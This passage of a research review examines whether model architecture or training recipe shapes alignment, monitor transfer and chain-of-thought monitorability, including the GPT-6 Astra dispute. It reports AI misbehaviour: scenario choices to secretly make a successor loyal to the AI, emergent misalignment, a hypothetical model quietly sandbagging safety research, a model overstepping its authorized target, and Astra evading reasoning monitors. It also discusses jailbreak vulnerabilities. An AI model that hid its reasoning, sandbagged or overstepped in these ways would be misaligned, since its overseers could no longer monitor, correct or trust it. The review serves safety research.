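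The gap was largest at the final layer. Three quarters of the way through the networks, it was only 0.014 on the first set and 0.004 on the second. Three of the transformers reorganize their activations sharply and in similar ways as they enter the last layer, while Mamba's activations change much less. Gabriel and colleagues don't know why. Averaged over all ten pairs, though, agreement was higher at the final layer than in the middle of the networks.

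Fitted maps largely removed Mamba's disadvantage. Gabriel and colleagues fitted flexible linear maps between pairs of models, then used a text's activations in one model to identify the same text in the other from 32 candidates. The most accurate map, between Mamba and the transformer SmolLM2, identified the right text 97 percent of the time. This suggests that much of the difference lies in how the activations are oriented and scaled.

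Rotations worked less well in the middle of the networks, where the results are harder to reconcile with Bosco and Srinivasan's. At the final layer, rotating all five models into a common space let the researchers find the right text more than 90 percent of the time. In the middle layers, the accuracy of rotations fell to between 26 and 40 percent, while flexible maps reached 56 to 67 percent, so even transformers' representations differ in shape there.

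The two studies used very different tasks, though. Picking one text out of 32 requires the models' representations to match in many details, while a harm probe only requires them to match on one broad distinction. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's results also suggest that this difference matters, since the two architectures' representations matched much more closely for particular kinds of fact than for text in general.

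### Agreement that comes from the data

Llama and Falcon-Mamba come from different companies with different training recipes, which makes the similarity in how they represent harm more impressive, but the recipes overlap. Falcon-Mamba was trained largely on web pages filtered from Common Crawl, a public archive of the internet, according to its technical report, *Falcon Mamba* (2024). *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) lists Llama among the model families trained on parts of the same archive. In the paper's experiments with image models and small language models, representations generally became more alike as the training sets shared more examples. The developers of Llama and Falcon-Mamba probably also trained them to refuse similar kinds of request.

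If shared data produced the agreement, that would support the view that how a model is trained matters more than its architecture. It would also mean that a company's monitoring probe might transfer to an SSM trained on ordinary web text but fail on one trained mostly on medical records or synthetic data, because of the training data rather than the state-space layers.

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) separated these causes for a much simpler concept, the last digit of a number. They trained models with about 300 million weights on the same 10 billion tokens, then tested whether a linear probe could read the last digit from each model's representations of the numbers 0 to 999. In the scores below, 0 means the probe did no better than guessing and 100 means it was always right. Muon and AdamW are optimizers.

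| Architecture | Trained with Muon | Trained with AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |

All three architectures learned the concept well. Muon raised the transformer's score by 13 points but lowered Mamba-2's by 3, and the choice of optimizer changed which architecture appeared to represent numbers best.

Changing the data had a bigger effect. When Fu and colleagues moved the numbers into unrelated texts, the transformer's score fell from 85.4 to 28.8. Architecture could matter as much, but only with a design developers no longer favor. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, scored close to zero on the original data until the researchers added residual connections, which transformers and Mamba already have.

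The LSTM's number representations had the same repeating patterns as the transformer's, with periods of 2, 5 and 10, but a probe could not read the last digit from them. The same patterns appear in the raw frequencies of numbers in the text, without any model. Two networks can therefore score high on a measure of similarity because both reflect the statistics of their data, even if neither has learned the concept in a usable form. This is less of a problem for Bosco and Srinivasan's results, because they tested whether the probe worked and whether interventions changed behavior.

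Researchers who pretrained transformers and SSMs several times to compare their refusal rates could use the same models to test whether representations of harm carry over between architectures. They would compare how well probes transfer between architectures with how well they transfer between seeds of the same architecture.

### The cost of moving a monitor

A transferred probe is useful mainly when labeled examples are scarce. Bosco and Srinivasan compared a direction carried over from Llama with one calculated from scratch in Falcon-Mamba. Both methods used the same 4 to 64 labeled prompts and were tested on a category of harm absent from the training data for both. When the threshold was set to flag 5 percent of harmless prompts, the transferred direction caught 74.2 percent of harmful prompts and the new one caught 62.8 percent. The advantage disappeared on familiar categories. The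 comparison doesn't count the many labels used to find the original direction in Llama, although a company with a working monitor will already have collected them.

A probe's threshold needs to be recalibrated even when its direction transfers. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) studied harm probes trained on base models and applied to later versions of the same models. The probes ranked prompts about as well as before, but a threshold chosen on one dataset did not work on another. On an independent set of prompts, the probes also flagged 29 to 42 percent of the harmless ones that sounded harmful. An AUROC near 1.00 on one test therefore does not guarantee that a probe will be usable as a detector.

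Bosco and Srinivasan found that detectors trained only on plain prompts learned to react to jailbreak templates, the standard text people put around forbidden requests. In the two transformers and the hybrid Zamba2, such a detector flagged every harmless prompt placed inside a template. Adding harmless prompts in templates to the training data fixed this everywhere except at the output of Zamba2's Mamba layers, where the detector still flagged all of them. A company that moved its monitor there would miss the problem if it tested only on plain prompts.

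Tools that depend on a dictionary of features take more work to move to SSMs. Nagaraj and colleagues could download an autoencoder for Pythia but had to train one for Mamba, because they found no good public one for its middle layers. Limited software support can also slow experiments. Gabriel and colleagues ran theirs on a laptop without Mamba's accelerated code, and processing a text took about 25 times as long as with the transformers. These problems arise because fewer people work on SSMs, and they should ease if the architecture becomes popular.

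### Refusal is only one part of alignment

A harm probe classifies requests as harmful or harmless, but it doesn't reveal the model's goals. A model with the goal of sabotaging its user's work could still recognize a request for a bomb recipe as harmful and decline it. Deception is harder to detect because it depends on how the model's answer relates to what the model represents as true.

There is some evidence that models share representations of deception. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on Qwen that also detected deception in Phi-3 and SmolLM2. To make the models comparable, it described each activation by its similarity to the activations for 48 neutral prompts. But all three models are transformers, so the result doesn't show that the probe would work on an SSM.

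Even in transformers, a single probe may not be enough to detect every type of deception. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that one general deception probe improved AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception after the fact improved it by 0.108. A company that relied on several probes would have to check each one on the new architecture, since success with one type of deception would not guarantee success with another.

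For SSMs, the closest evidence is still Paulo and colleagues' experiment with Alice and Bob, where probes recovered true answers from a Mamba model that was giving false ones. But they had trained the model to make errors whenever it saw a particular name, which is much simpler than misleading someone to achieve a goal.

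## Keeping the architecture and changing the recipe

Fine-tuning an existing network costs far less than pretraining a new one, so many more experiments have changed the recipe than the architecture. The recipe experiments cover every stage of training, though not equally well.

### Pretraining on stories about AI

Web text contains a lot of writing about AI, including science fiction about murderous computers and research papers about deceptive models. A model that learns to predict this text may also learn what people expect an AI assistant to do, and then do it. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) with four transformers of 6.9 billion weights each. They trained each model on about 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens in midtraining, a stage that adds longer and higher-quality documents.

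The four models were trained on different text about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers replaced most documents about AI, about 9 percent of the pretraining text, with other pages. The remaining two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI takes the misaligned action in one model's synthetic documents and the aligned action in the other's.

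Tice and colleagues then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The researchers had written the synthetic documents around 2,671 of these questions and held out the other 1,503.

| Misaligned choices before post-training | Questions behind the documents | Held-out questions |
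|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Documents about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned-AI documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned-AI documents added | 9% | 6% |

All four models have the same architecture, so architecture can't explain the 42-point gap between the two sets of synthetic documents. Pretraining was too expensive to repeat with other seeds, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

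A model that picks at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so the ordinary model, at 45 percent, shows very little preference either way. The researchers had also generated about 2,800 aligned documents for each question in the first column, so that column is close to a test of what the model had just read. The held-out questions are a better test, although the same language model wrote both sets of questions in the same format.

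The team then gave all four models the same fine-tuning and preference training, using Olmo 3's data. With a standing instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model that had read about aligned AIs. After more than two million example conversations, a 25-point gap remained from a difference in 1 percent of the earlier training text. The safety examples in Olmo 3's data mostly concern misuse, such as requests for toxic content, so examples about deception or power-seeking might have narrowed the gap further.

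The model pretrained on text about misaligned AIs did better after post-training than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier to target in later training. If so, a developer can't predict a chatbot's behavior just from how favorably its pretraining data portray AI.

A developer also doesn't need to train a model from scratch to use this method. The researchers took a finished base model and trained it on one billion more tokens, half of them from documents about aligned AI. After post-training, it chose the misaligned action 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent for the model trained on about ten times as many such documents throughout training. Versions of the method lowered the average score on seven capability tests by 2 to 4 points.

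### Whether the effect survives reasoning training

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tried the same documents on a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 aligned-AI documents and another on 230,000 misaligned-AI documents, and gave a third copy neither set. They then trained all three to reason, using fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and similar tasks. None had any safety training, which could have hidden or amplified the documents' effect.

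The three copies ranked in the expected order on the scenario questions from Tice and colleagues, but they differed less than in the original experiment, and all three behaved better.

The copies did not keep this order on more realistic tests. The chat tests included resampled turns from ChatGPT conversations that tend to elicit deception. On most chat tests, the aligned and misaligned copies scored about the same. Both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither set of documents. On a test of concern for people's long-term well-being, the copy trained on misaligned documents did better than the copy trained on aligned ones. On agentic tests, such as coding problems that a model can pass only by cheating, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

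OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents made alignment a more salient topic, which may have helped the models learn good behavior during reinforcement learning. Scores on nearly all the chat tests rose during that stage, whichever documents the model had read. If models simply imitated the AIs they had read about, the two sets should have pushed behavior in opposite directions.

The two experiments agree on questions close to the documents. Elsewhere they are hard to compare, because OpenAI trained on the documents alone instead of mixing them with ordinary text, and ran each condition once. Tice and colleagues' models were too weak for agentic tests and never had reinforcement learning. So pretraining data can clearly change which of two described actions a transformer picks, but there is little evidence yet that it changes what a reasoning model does when it acts as an agent.

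### Two safety objectives on the same model

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of an o4-mini-like model, trained at OpenAI, that differed only in their method of safety training. Both had the same architecture, pretraining data, amount of safety training and other post-training. In most comparisons of safety methods, something else changes too.

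The first version learned when to refuse. With this older method, the outcome depends heavily on how a request sounds. OpenAI's o3, which was trained this way, gave full technical details for igniting a fireworks material from a distance when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused when the user asked for the same information more bluntly.

The second version learned to make its output safe, whatever the request sounded like. During reinforcement learning, one grader scored how helpful each answer was, $h$, and another how well it complied with the safety policy, $s$, both from 0 to 1. The reward was their product:

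$$r = h \times s$$

As an invented example, suppose a detailed answer to a dangerous question gets $h = 1$ and $s = 0$, so its reward is zero. A bare refusal is safe but nearly useless, so it might get $1 \times 0.1 = 0.1$. An answer that declines the dangerous details, explains the risk and points to a lawful alternative might get $1 \times 0.6 = 0.6$. Training on refusals alone doesn't teach a model to prefer the last answer to the bare refusal.

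Human reviewers compared the two versions on 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior. They judged 90 percent of the second version's answers safe, compared with 87 percent of the first's. They found the second version's answer more helpful in 53 percent of pairs and the first's in 30 percent. The share of clearly unsafe answers fell by a third. In automated grading on about 9,000 ChatGPT prompts, the second version was safer on requests with unclear intent and about as safe on openly malicious ones. Its safe answers to the malicious requests were more helpful by more than one point on a four-point scale.

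The new objective therefore changed the rate of unsafe answers only slightly, but the model lost much less usefulness in exchange for safety. If alignability is measured by that loss, the same network became easier to align.

Yuan and colleagues also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which was trained with the new method. GPT-5 Thinking scored 9 points higher on safety for requests with unclear intent and 10 points higher for malicious ones. But the two models also differ in architecture, data and capability. Since the controlled pair showed no clear gain on malicious requests, we can't attribute the whole 10 points to the new objective. The objective may work better on stronger models, as Yuan and colleagues propose, or another difference may be responsible.

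### How the training method changes the refusal direction

Training methods can also change how a model computes a refusal. In one set of experiments, researchers fine-tuned the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B on 16,000 general and 4,000 safety examples, using three methods. The first trained models to imitate example answers, and the second trained them to imitate answers that came with written reasoning from a stronger model. The third, ORPO, trained them on pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers then estimated each model's refusal direction.

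In all three models, the directions from plain imitation and from ORPO were closer to each other than to the direction from reasoning. Because the pattern held across models, the training method is the most likely cause. The reasoning added training text, though, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the method from the data.

Both the training method and the model affected which parts of the network most influenced refusal. In Llama, an attention head had the most influence after plain imitation, while feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, had the most after the other methods. In Qwen, feed-forward layers had the most influence under every method.

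Plain imitation left Llama and Gemma especially open to jailbreaks that use role-play or similar framing, and the other two methods reduced this. Qwen mostly resisted such jailbreaks under every method but was vulnerable to requests in scrambled or encoded text. The effect of the training method therefore seems to depend on the model, although the three models differ in pretraining data as well as in details of their architecture. The results also mean that a company whose monitor relies on the refusal direction should recheck it after changing post-training, even if the architecture stays the same.

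### Emergent misalignment and the dispute over its size

Fine-tuning that has no obvious connection to safety can change a model's alignment in surprising ways. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes the original case of what researchers call emergent misalignment. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, and the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money.

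Emergent misalignment is an example of underdetermination. A model can fit thousands of examples of insecure code by learning to write insecure code or by learning to behave badly in general, and the examples don't distinguish the two. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) cites earlier evidence that models learn the general solution more easily. Tice and colleagues tried to prevent the effect by adding documents about aligned AI to pretraining, but did not succeed.

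Researchers disagree about how common the effect is, partly because they measure it differently. The researchers who discovered it reported a misalignment rate of 20 percent on eight questions they had picked after seeing the results, but only 6 percent on 48 questions they had registered in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore wrote 240 unfinished sentences for *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that don't invite harmful answers, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, as a control, on secure code, then had another language model score the completions from 0 to 10. DeepSeek-V3.1 completed the sentence about betrayal by ending the friendship when trained on secure code, but described an armed confrontation when trained on insecure code.

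Only 2 of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, had an insecure version that was significantly worse than the secure one with both random seeds. Three others showed the effect with one seed. Across the open models and GPT-4o, the size of the effect had a correlation of 0.67 with the number of weights, and the effect was consistent only in models with more than 200 billion weights.

Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the misalignment to excessive training. They saved each model every five steps and found that, on average, models had acquired 93 percent of the coding skill by the last save before misalignment became statistically significant. In five of the seven affected runs, a developer could have stopped before that point and kept at least 90 percent of the skill. But these earlier versions may already be somewhat misaligned, because a difference can exist before it reaches statistical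 significance.

The result also depends heavily on the data. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 models became misaligned. The misalignment appeared early, after 39 percent of the training progress on average, and stopping before it appeared always meant losing more than a tenth of the skill. Part of the reason is that some of the 240 sentences concern human safety, which is close to the subject of bad medical advice. Even so, we can't infer much about other kinds of bad data from a finding that the effect is rare after training on insecure code.

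Zhang and colleagues found that, in most cases, the better a model fit training data such as risky financial advice, the more misaligned it became. They tried several learning-rate schedules and found no run that fit the data equally well with much less misalignment. This doesn't necessarily contradict the results for code, because financial advice is probably closer than code to the questions they asked. The loss can also keep falling after a model has learned the skill that an evaluator measures.

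The same team also looked at the model before the narrow fine-tuning. The pretrained and misaligned models' scores on each question had an average correlation of about 0.3, at least in the two larger sets of questions. Activations from before the narrow fine-tuning predicted 20 to 50 percent of the variation among questions. The misbehavior therefore depends partly on what the model had already learned and partly on the bad data, since different datasets produced different patterns in the same model.

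Even an apparent repair of a misaligned model can be an artifact of the training data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to repair the model, and it then stayed aligned when they trained it on risky advice again. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid repair largely disappeared, and more risky advice could misalign the model again. They tested only one model, but a comparison of architectures could easily go wrong in the same way if one network responded more strongly than another to the length of its training answers.

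### How much depends on the data and how much on the model

Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark, EMERGE, to compare emergent misalignment across models. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 harmful datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehavior, including deception, hallucination and discrimination. They left out any test question on the same subject as the fine-tuning data. For each behavior, they compared the model's rate before training, $r$, with its rate afterward, $r'$:

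$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

The score is 0 if nothing changed and 1 if the model now misbehaves every time. Dividing by $1 - r$ makes a small rise count for more when the model already misbehaved often. Gemma-4-31B, for instance, already answered deceptively about 70 percent of the time on these questions, so a rise of 12 points gave it a deception score of 0.425.

| Model | Average score over 13 datasets |
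|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 |

The models kept a similar order across the 13 datasets, with an average rank correlation of 0.80 between datasets, so consistent differences between models account for about four fifths of the variation in ranks. But ranking the models separately on each dataset removes differences in how harmful the datasets are overall. For example, the sycophancy and hallucination datasets had average scores of 0.33 and 0.31, more than twice the score for bad financial advice.

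Domingues and colleagues don't divide the total variation between datasets and models, and any division would depend on the range of datasets they sampled. They chose 13 datasets that earlier work had linked to emergent misalignment, and where a dataset came in several strengths, they used the most blatant. They also trained each model on harmless versions, nearly all of which had the same prompts but good answers. Models trained on the harmless versions scored −0.023 on average, compared with 0.233 for those trained on the harmful versions. If the harmless versions counted as datasets too, the data would explain much more of the variation.

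The two factors interact. Good answers left nearly every model about where it started, while bad answers changed some models a lot and others hardly at all. But each combination was trained only once, and Schreiber and Goldstein's results show that a second seed can change the conclusion about a model.

Differences between models also don't necessarily come from architecture. Seven of the eight models are transformers, with scores ranging from 0.079 to 0.565, but they differ in size, pretraining data and post-training as well as in details of their design. Ministral-3-14B lost 6.7 points of capability during fine-tuning, and this damage may account for part of its high score. Size had no clear relationship with the score, but the largest model has 70 billion weights, well below the size at which Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment after training on insecure code.

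The eighth model, Qwen3.8-27B, is a hybrid with 48 state-space layers and 16 attention layers, and it barely changed. This may reflect how it was fine-tuned rather than any resistance to emergent misalignment in hybrids. Domingues and colleagues used LoRA, which saves compute by freezing the original weights and training small additions to some of them. They applied these additions to the feed-forward parts of all 64 layers and the attention in 16, but not to the state-space components that move information between positions. They suggest that this may have limited what the fine-tuning could change.

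Another of their checks makes the result even less informative, because it suggests that the hybrid, Qwen3.8-27B, never learned the bad behavior and so had little to spread. After training on made-up facts, Qwen had a hallucination score of 0.000 on subjects outside the training data, while Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.974. Qwen's sycophancy score didn't rise after training on sycophantic answers either. The check used only 23 questions for hallucination and 71 for sycophancy. Gemma-4-31B, a transformer, scored just 0.010 and 0.053 on the same checks, so failure to learn from this recipe isn't limited to hybrids.

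Schreiber and Goldstein claim that size matters more than architecture. An earlier study had found mixtures of experts less vulnerable, but the two models that were consistently misaligned in their experiments are large mixtures of experts. However, every open model they tested above 200 billion weights is a mixture of experts, so they can't separate the effect of architecture from that of size with their data.

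Comparing DeepSeek-V3.1 with its base version is more informative, because the two have the same architecture and 671 billion weights but differ in post-training. Training on insecure code lowered the alignment score of the post-trained version by an average of 3.74 points and that of the base version by 1.82. The base version's decline was significant with only one of the two seeds, so the ratio between the two declines is uncertain, but earlier training may strongly affect how much damage later training does.

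### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning could make a model's alignment better or worse, because very different behavior can earn the same reward. The rising chat scores in OpenAI's midtraining experiment are encouraging, because the architecture stayed fixed and the rewards were for mathematics, code and similar tasks, not for safety. More reinforcement learning changed the chat and agentic test scores more than the choice of documents did. On the scenario questions, though, the aligned and untouched copies' scores stayed level or fell slightly.

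Reinforcement learning might also teach a model to do worse work without disclosing it. In a hypothetical case, a model completes 40 percent of a set of coding tasks when the prompt describes them as product development but only 30 percent when it describes them as safety research, and its responses never mention the difference to the user. This would make the model less useful for safety work and harder to verify.

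A developer could look for the cause by testing versions of the model saved at different points in training. A model's architecture normally stays the same throughout reinforcement learning, so a gap that grew during this stage would be good evidence that the training contributed. Part of the growth could still come from rising ability, since a model that completes only 5 percent of the tasks can't have a gap of 10 points. The developer should also measure the gap as a share of the completed work, which is a quarter in this example.

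A comparison between a model and its predecessor is weaker evidence, because the architecture may have changed too. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's new features include a looped design called recurrent depth. OpenAI attributes little or none of the drop in monitorability to this design, but the article expresses doubt about that claim. The two models probably also differ in data, size and reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't show which change reduced monitorability.

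OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra did better than Sol on a test of whether a model stays within its authorized target when a task is difficult or impossible. Sol went beyond the target 48 percent of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. If recurrent depth made models harder to align in general, this improvement would need a separate explanation, such as better training on this kind of boundary. Training the same looped network with different rewards would show how much of the lost monitorability depends on the recipe, and training a network without loops on Astra's recipe would show whether the loops matter.

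### Nearly all of these models are transformers

Someone who thinks architecture matters could accept almost all of these results, because researchers have tried many recipes but mostly on transformers. The results show that a transformer's alignment can change a great deal with its recipe. They don't show that a state-space model would respond in the same way, or that replacing the transformer would make less difference than changing the recipe.

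That row still affects how we should compare architectures. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, two networks with the same architecture and post-training ended up 25 points apart because of documents that made up 1 percent of one network's pretraining text. An engineer comparing two commercial chatbots would probably not know about such a difference and could easily attribute the gap to architecture. A gap of that size between a released transformer and hybrid is therefore weak evidence about architecture unless the developers used closely matched data.

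Researchers could start on a second row with fairly little compute, using Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid. They would train one copy of each base model on the extra billion tokens that Tice and colleagues used, half of them from aligned-AI documents, and another copy on a billion tokens without those documents. All four models would then get the same post-training. Tice and colleagues needed about 20,000 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, to train a similar-sized model on 550 billion tokens. At that rate, an extra billion tokens would take about 36 hours per model, not counting post-training.

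The two base models differ in more than architecture, so the important measure would be how much the documents lowered each model's rate of misaligned choices. If the rate fell by 25 percentage points in the transformer and 10 in the hybrid, the recipe's effect would seem to depend on the architecture, though other differences between the base models could contribute. Similar falls would suggest that the recipe carries over between the two architectures.

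Researchers could also use the same pair to test for emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on reckless medical advice would be a better choice than fine-tuning on insecure code, since it affected all 12 of Schreiber and Goldstein's models. The fine-tuning would have to update the hybrid's recurrent layers, and the researchers should confirm that both models had learned to give bad medical advice before comparing how far the misbehavior spread.

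## Checking whether architecture changes how readable a model's reasoning is

Architecture affects monitorability more directly than it affects refusal or honesty, because it limits how much reasoning a model can do before it has to write something.

### Why long reasoning passes through text

A transformer produces each token by running its input through a fixed stack of layers. Attention lets each position use results from earlier positions, but only results from the layer below. Information therefore moves forward through the text and up through the layers. It returns to the bottom of the stack only when the model writes a token, which every layer can then work on.

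Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argued that any sufficiently long sequential calculation must pass through the chain of thought. In a 60-layer network, a calculation that needs 60,000 sequential layer steps takes at least 1,000 passes through the network, and each pass has to send information to the next through a written token. The chain of thought is the model's working memory for such a calculation, and a monitor can read it.

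The limit applies only to steps that depend on one another. A single pass can compare many possibilities in parallel, so a model may do a lot of work before it writes a word, as long as that work doesn't require too many steps in sequence.

Korbak and colleagues distinguish this necessity to think out loud from a propensity to do so. Models often write out reasoning they could have done silently. A monitor can catch misbehavior in either case, but a propensity is less dependable because further training could remove it without making the model worse at its task. Some harmful actions need little reasoning, so monitoring for them relies on the propensity alone.

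Even if a model needs to write out its reasoning, people may not be able to understand the text, since the model could in principle use words in a private sense. Korbak and colleagues think that current models mostly don't, because pretraining on human text gives them a strong tendency to use language as people do. But they warn that heavy reinforcement learning might move the reasoning away from plain English, and that rewards influencing the reasoning text, even indirectly, might make it a less faithful record. They also warn that new architectures might make the text unnecessary.

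The argument needs adjusting for SSMs and hybrids because their recurrent layers update their state at every token, which lets them follow a long series of simple changes without writing anything down. These layers don't send information back to earlier layers either. A useful test would be whether Olmo Hybrid writes down less of this tracking than Olmo 3 does.

### How loops add depth

A network's computational depth is the number of layer steps in one pass from input to output. For an ordinary transformer, that is simply its number of layers, $L$. If a looped transformer runs a block of $b$ layers $r$ times instead of once, each extra run adds $b$ steps:

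$$\text{depth} = L + b(r-1)$$

Take an invented network with 60 layers that runs 20 of them four times. Its depth is 60 + 20 × 3 = 120, double the original, although it stores no more weights. It could finish the 60,000-step calculation in 500 passes instead of 1,000, which might leave a monitor with half as much text. (The saving could be smaller, because a network may not make good use of every step.)

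Some real models loop more than this. Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* describes ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking 2.6B, which runs all 48 of its layers four times, giving it a depth of 192.

An ordinary transformer with 120 separate layers would have the same depth as the invented network, and the same limit on unwritten reasoning. Looping reduces the number of weights but not the amount of computation, and as Raschka explains, each run also needs its own stored keys and values. But a developer can change the number of runs far more easily than the number of layers, which worries safety researchers more than any particular number of runs.

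*Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) describes a looped network with only seven million weights that solved 97.9 percent of a set of extremely hard Sudokus. Looped networks tend to get worse after too many loops, because later updates overwrite correct intermediate results. This one learns which earlier computations to keep, and it was still improving beyond 20,000 effective steps, all of them in its internal states. This makes it harder to argue that loops will stop being useful after the first few, although a tiny Sudoku solver is very different from a language model.

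The limit would disappear if a model passed its activations to the next step instead of a written token. It could then reason for any number of steps without producing text. Researchers call this unreadable reasoning "neuralese". A looped transformer must still write a token after every pass, so its reasoning is not neuralese in this sense, though the difference shrinks as the number of loops grows.

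### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

On September 1, 2026, *The Information* reported that OpenAI's forthcoming Astra used recurrent depth, citing a person with knowledge of its development. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, responded that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). The article suggested that Astra used only a limited amount of recurrence, but Greenblatt was mainly concerned that a company that had started using it could keep adding loops until the model did nearly all its reasoning in activations. Several experts told Kahn that they were worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

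Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". That reassured some critics, including Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who had called the report very bad if true and now described the architecture as only a minor increase in depth. Hashim points out that GPT-4 could do little in one pass, so a model at most twice as deep should still have to write down much of its reasoning.

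The hypothetical 120-layer case would only just satisfy Pachocki's description, and so would a transformer with twice as many ordinary layers. Raschka therefore doesn't treat the statement as confirmation that Astra has loops, though he thinks it highly likely that it does. The difference hardly matters for monitorability, because depth is what limits how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down. Pachocki's figure has a different weakness, which is that two networks of equal depth can differ a great deal in how much reasoning they fit into that depth.

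The system card, OpenAI's safety report on the model, then showed that monitorability had fallen. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes it at length. A monitor that saw only the chain of thought had lower recall on Astra than on earlier models, meaning it caught a smaller share of the misbehavior. Astra writes less reasoning, which leaves less evidence to find. OpenAI also found that Astra was better than its predecessors at evading monitors that read only its reasoning. Monitors that also see the model's actions still work reliably, according to OpenAI's Tomek Korbak, a lead author on the 2025 paper.

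Two other measurements changed sharply. The first was control over the chain of thought, meaning how often a model succeeds when told to reason in a particular style. For chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9 percent of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1 percent and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7 percent. The second was the length of the mathematics problems Astra could solve with no written reasoning, measured by the time a person would need. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated this at about 30 minutes, by far the best result for any GPT model, but cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training.

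Korbak attributed the fall in monitorability to a jump in intelligence, not to architecture or direct training pressure on the reasoning. Pachocki listed several contributing factors. Models now reason in complicated settings where their thinking mixes with messages to people and other AIs, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models have also become better at reasoning about their own reasoning, and better pretraining makes them smarter even when they don't write their reasoning out. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), an essay on keeping increasingly capable AI aligned, Pachocki conceded that OpenAI can rely less and less on chain-of-thought monitoring.

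*Astra is hard to monitor* accepts that capability explains much of the drop but argues that the drop is larger than the trend predicts. By the article's estimate, a model with Astra's general ability should manage problems of 5 to 9 minutes without written reasoning. The measured figure is 30 minutes, which is 3.3 to 6 times as long. The article suggests that the cause is recurrent depth, an unannounced change in training, or pretraining text that now contains many accounts of how AI companies monitor reasoning.

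OpenAI could also have put pressure on the reasoning by accident. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, during some of the reinforcement learning for recent OpenAI models, the automated graders could see the chain of thought they were supposed to ignore. Anthropic made the same mistake with some of its models. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, which found evidence that its mistake had not damaged monitorability.

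### What would separate capability from architecture

The two explanations overlap more than the dispute suggests. If loops let a model solve harder problems without writing out its reasoning, they make it more capable, so Astra would fall near the trend line on a plot of monitorability against capability. The plot would then seem to rule out the architecture as the cause of the change, even though the architecture was responsible. A larger change than the trend predicts would show that something besides capability changed or that the trend was wrong, but it wouldn't identify loops as the cause.

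The success rate for controlling the chain of thought rose more than ninefold between GPT-5.5 Thinking and Sol, and a little less than fourfold between Sol and Astra. If recurrent depth was new in Astra, as the reports imply, something else must have caused the first rise and could well have contributed to the second. In percentage points, though, the second rise is about three times the first (44.8 against 14.4), so the critics can still point to an acceleration.

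*Astra is hard to monitor* also reports that monitorability fell mainly on tests where the reasoning could incriminate the model, such as those involving destructive actions, and stayed nearly perfect or close to Sol's on some others. Extra depth should reduce written reasoning, incriminating or not, wherever the work is short enough to fit into one pass. A fall concentrated in incriminating cases therefore looks more like an effect of training than of depth. But the tests also differ in how much written reasoning they require, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the two effects.

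Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are declining in the frontier models AISI tests before release, some faster than the researchers had expected. A broad decline would be hard to attribute to one company's design choice, but loops could still have made Astra's decline steeper.

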